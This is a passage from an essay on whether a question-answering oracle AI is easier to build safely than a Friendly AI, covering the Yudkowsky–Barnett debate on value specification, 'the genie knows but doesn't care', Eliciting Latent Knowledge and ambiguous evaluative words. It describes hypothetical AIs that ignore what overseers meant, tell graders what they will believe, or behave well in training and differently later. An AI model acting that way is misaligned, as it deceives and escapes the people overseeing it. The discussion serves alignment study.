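2. "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" is a question in English.
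3. The correct answer is the code of a Friendly AI.
4. So whoever can build the oracle can also get a Friendly AI, just by asking.
5. So building the oracle is at least as hard as building a Friendly AI.

The argument is weakest at its first step. An oracle could reply that people disagree about what is right and ask which standard to use, just as the patient's oracle could ask for *q*. It would still be accurate on most of the questions people ask. So the argument rules out an easy-to-build oracle that answers everything, but it doesn't rule out an easier one that declines some questions.

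A long answer does not always need a long specification. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the best first move even though nobody knows what it is. If a builder had equally exact rules for "right", she could leave the oracle to work out their consequences. Nobody has such rules, so the builder would have to describe what makes an action right, or at least say whose judgement the oracle should follow.

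An oracle could answer Yudkowsky's question without sharing human values. It could print the code for a perfectly good AI and be indifferent to what happened next. But people would be foolish to run the code unless they had strong reasons to think that the oracle had answered as they meant. So the argument supports the view that the oracle needs a great deal of information and a very reliable motive to answer as people mean.

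Yudkowsky also asks why such an oracle would need human questioners if it already knew what they should ask. In the comments, he wrote that Bostrom's proposal should be called a "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders would still have to do all of the theoretical work.

### The complexity argument once interpretation counts

Armstrong and his co-authors think an accurate oracle is much easier to build than a Friendly AI. But Armstrong's argument from agreement left open how much it takes to specify the concepts that opposed groups share.

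Let *C* be everything an oracle needs in order to interpret questions, including ordinary concepts and facts about human purposes. Let *V* be one group's values, and let *K*(*V* | *C*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *V* when *C* is already available. Let *a* be the length of the instruction to stay in the box and answer questions as people mean them, written for a system that has *C*. A safe autonomous AI presumably needs *C* too, since it would have to know what people are before it could treat them well. Then, roughly,

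length for an autonomous AI ÷ length for an oracle = [*K*(*C*) + *K*(*V* | *C*)] / [*K*(*C*) + *a*].

Nobody knows the actual sizes of these quantities, but invented numbers show how the ratio behaves. If *K*(*V* | *C*) is a million bits and *a* and *C* are a thousand bits each, the autonomous AI needs a specification about 500 times as long as the oracle's. If *C* is instead a billion bits, the autonomous AI's specification is only 0.1% longer. Armstrong's conclusion that the oracle is simpler still holds, but his "many orders of magnitude" depends on interpretation requiring very few bits.

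Language models change the calculation again, because they have already learned much of *C*. A commenter in a later debate about them wrote that the relevant measure is a goal's complexity relative to the system's world model. That means comparing *K*(*V* | *C*) with *a*, which in this example are a million bits and a thousand bits, so Armstrong's ratio is large again. But the ratio is no longer large if a short instruction such as "do what this group values" can specify *V*, just as "answer as people mean" specifies the intended readings.

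Program length is probably a poor guide to difficulty anyway. One participant in that debate joked that a very short program could now specify human values by calling GPT and asking what is good. Someone answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also short, and solves nothing. A defender of the idea replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model built into the system would have neither problem. Even if so, the system may not follow a short instruction reliably.

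There are better reasons to expect an oracle to be easier. A person can read a bad answer before anyone acts on it, and groups can use the same oracle without first agreeing on what the future should look like. People can also test its accuracy. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggests thoroughly checking a random sample of, say, a thousand answers the oracle has already given. If all thousand were right, its error rate would very likely be below 0.3%. This works only if people could solve the questions themselves given enough time, and the checkers would need to know what each asker had meant.

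Armstrong writes that anyone who completely solved the problem of controlling an oracle's motivation would have a Friendly AI, though partial success would still help. He also describes a trade-off between teaching a system to behave safely through rewards and writing a utility function with the same effect. Teaching, which is mostly how today's language models are made, is easier, but it is much harder to find out what rewards have taught a system than to check that it follows a written utility function.

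### The genie that knows but doesn't care

A natural objection is that builders needn't supply any of this information, because understanding comes with capability. On this view, a machine that couldn't understand "Is there any coffee left?" couldn't cure a disease either. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore raised this objection to stories in which a superintelligence, told to make humans happy, puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He thought a system so confused about what people mean could never have become powerful.

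According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong post about that dispute, Yudkowsky expects the AI to understand perfectly well that its programmers didn't want the drip. It would listen to their protests and update its beliefs about them, but carry on because nobody had programmed it to pursue what they wanted. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, summed this up in 2013 by saying that the genie knows but doesn't care. He added that programmers have to give a system its goal at the start, when it understands little, so they can't rely on its later understanding to work out what to write.

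The objection is therefore a good one about information, and it leaves the motive untouched.

Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) became the centre of the later argument. It describes an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a wish comes true. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and an explosion throws her out. The device treats any future in which he presses its Regret Button as very bad, but a burning beam falls and crushes him before he can press it.

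Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asked what GPT-4 implied for stories like this. He was writing about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares worked. An AI can fail to do what someone intends because the instructions don't capture the intention, or because it isn't trying to follow them. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had expected both problems to be hard. Soares, for example, had used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called the scene pretty realistic.

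Barnett accepted that MIRI never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people. His claim was about value identification, producing an explicit function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. He said GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked which outcomes were good, about as reliably as an average person, and usually did what users meant instead of what they literally said. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, but he thought MIRI should conclude that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, was easier than it had believed.

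Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would give a thumbs-up. In his view, getting information into a system's predictions is straightforward in theory, but getting it into the system's preferences is hard. The parable was about how much information has to go into the preferences. He has since put the amount between a hundred and a billion bits, using 13,333 as a stand-in. If a system's preferences settled at random, the chance of getting 13,333 bits right would be about one in 10⁴⁰¹⁴.

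Soares objected that easy moral questions are the wrong test. An AI may know that someone should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but he thinks the hard part is finding concepts that stay good when a very powerful system pursues them as far as it can.

Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". Barnett meant roughly the judgements people give when asked. MIRI's researchers often meant what people would want after much longer and better reflection. To interpret "Is this drug safe?", an oracle needs to know about values in Barnett's sense, such as what risk the patient would call acceptable. It would need to know about values in the other sense only for questions about what people ought to want.

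Barnett seems right that something important changed. He quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who admits that the two of them hadn't expected AI to handle language this well before it could match people at science in general. If systems understand human intentions before they become dangerous, developers can use that understanding in training, which Bensinger's point about timing seemed to rule out. But the replies are right that a system's knowledge of what people want is weak evidence about what it will do. Reviewing his post a year later, Barnett put more emphasis on behaviour, writing that language models understand what users mean and usually do it.

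### Whether the gap is the same for a system that only answers

Mickey's broom could know exactly what he wanted and still measure its success by the amount of water in the cauldron. But if an oracle is scored against an answer key based on what questioners meant, it scores well by using what it knows about their intentions. Training then rewards both understanding what people mean and using that understanding. For ordinary questions, this should make the gap between the two much smaller than it was for the imagined genies.

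A model that interprets a request correctly doesn't always carry it out, even when nobody gains from the failure. One user spent about a year asking older versions of ChatGPT for a poem that didn't rhyme. They nearly always wrote one that did, although they could identify the rhyming words when asked. An earlier model without the later training in following instructions had no trouble with the task. So the ChatGPT models presumably interpreted the request correctly, but something in the later training kept producing rhymes.

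An oracle could model what an asker means without being trained to answer the question in that sense. The gap is widest where the asker wants the truth but the oracle's score depends on what the graders believe. Such an oracle would resemble the human simulator in Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), which gives the answer a human would believe even when the model has information that contradicts it.

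It may be misleading to talk about caring. Several of Barnett's commenters disagreed about whether a language model prefers anything or only predicts. One pointed out that a model outputs only probabilities for the next token, and that programmers decide what to do with them. Another asked how anyone could claim to know that a model predicts human preferences without having them, when training so plainly changes how it behaves. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues designed their 2026 version of Scientist AI to have no preferences about what happens in the world. Such a system needs the right training target instead of a motive. Its builders still have to find out whether it keeps to that target on questions they can't check, because having no preferences doesn't guarantee that it will.

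The wider dispute is no closer to agreement. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host suggested to Soares that ChatGPT and Claude mostly seem to be trying to help. Soares replied that an AI can mostly do what people want in training and then do nothing like it once it becomes more capable. He compared this with human evolution, in which people evolved to enjoy sex because it led to children, and then invented contraception. According to *Book Review*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the book's basic case is that developers don't yet know how to give an AI specific goals and have only added superficial tendencies to comply.

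Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book doesn't contain the evidence needed to support its title. A review in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions the book doesn't settle. By 2026 some people were arguing that nearly everything written about AI risk before 2022 had assumed that nobody could convey intentions to a computer, and that this assumption was now false. They still conceded that models' good behaviour is brittle and that the problem, though now tractable, isn't solved.

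For oracles, the evidence from language models supports the optimists about information. It also supports them to a fair extent about motive, on questions whose answers people can check. Soares's warning applies mainly to questions they can't check, which are the ones for which people would most want a superhuman oracle.

### When askers mean different things by one word

In the cases so far, the asker had one meaning and the oracle had to find it. But an answer key may have to work for millions of people who use the same word differently.

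The cases are easy when people want different facts, as the swimmer and the person planning wedding photos do when they ask whether the lake is clean. In a conversation, the answer key should use the asker's meaning. If the oracle publishes one answer for everybody, it should give both facts, because answering only the majority's meaning would mislead the minority.

The asker's own definition of a word isn't always what he means by it, though. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He is mistaken by doctors' definition, since arthritis affects only joints. If he asked an oracle whether it had spread there, an oracle that followed his private definition would say "yes". But he presumably wants to use the word as doctors do, and he would be better served by hearing that something else is wrong with his thigh. Similarly, most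 people can't tell an elm from a beech, and they rely on others who can to fix what "elm" means. Putnam called this reliance the division of linguistic labour.

People defer to experts on only part of the meaning of thick words. A patient who asks whether a drug is safe will usually trust a regulator about how many people it kills, but she may not let the regulator decide how much risk is worth taking to treat her migraine. The key could follow the experts on the description and the patient on the evaluation. That requires separating description from evaluation, which is fairly easy for "safe" but may be impossible for "cruel".

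Some askers disagree about the evaluation itself. A pig farmer and a vegetarian may know the same facts about a farm and ask an oracle whether it is cruel. If the key follows each asker's own standard, the oracle says "no" to the farmer and "yes" to the vegetarian. Each answer is accurate by that asker's standard, but the oracle has agreed with both sides of their argument. Hare would have said that it misread them. In his best-known example, a missionary and a tribe of cannibals apply the word "good" to quite different people, the missionary to the gentle and the cannibals to those who collect scalps. Both use the word to praise, so they disagree about whom to praise, not about what the word means. The farmer and the vegetarian likewise disagree about the farm, and they want to know who is right.

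If the key instead uses one standard for everybody, whoever writes it has taken a side. The remaining option is to leave out the word "cruel" and report how much space the pigs have, what signs of pain they show, and what proportion of people who know these facts would call the farm cruel. That seems the best policy for an oracle with many users, though it is less helpful to someone who came for advice.

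This also limits the agreement that Armstrong described. Hitler and Gandhi would write the same entry for the mass of Mars, but very different entries for "How many people did the government murder last year?", because they disagreed about which killings were murders. They could share an oracle that reported only the number of deaths and how each person died.

When nobody chooses a standard for a model, it picks one up from its training data. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* describes an experiment in which a 2021 version of GPT-3, with very little further training, summarized laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. The model presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. An Australian who asked that model whether the policy had made people freer might have meant freedom from being shot, but the model would probably have answered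 about the freedom to own a gun.
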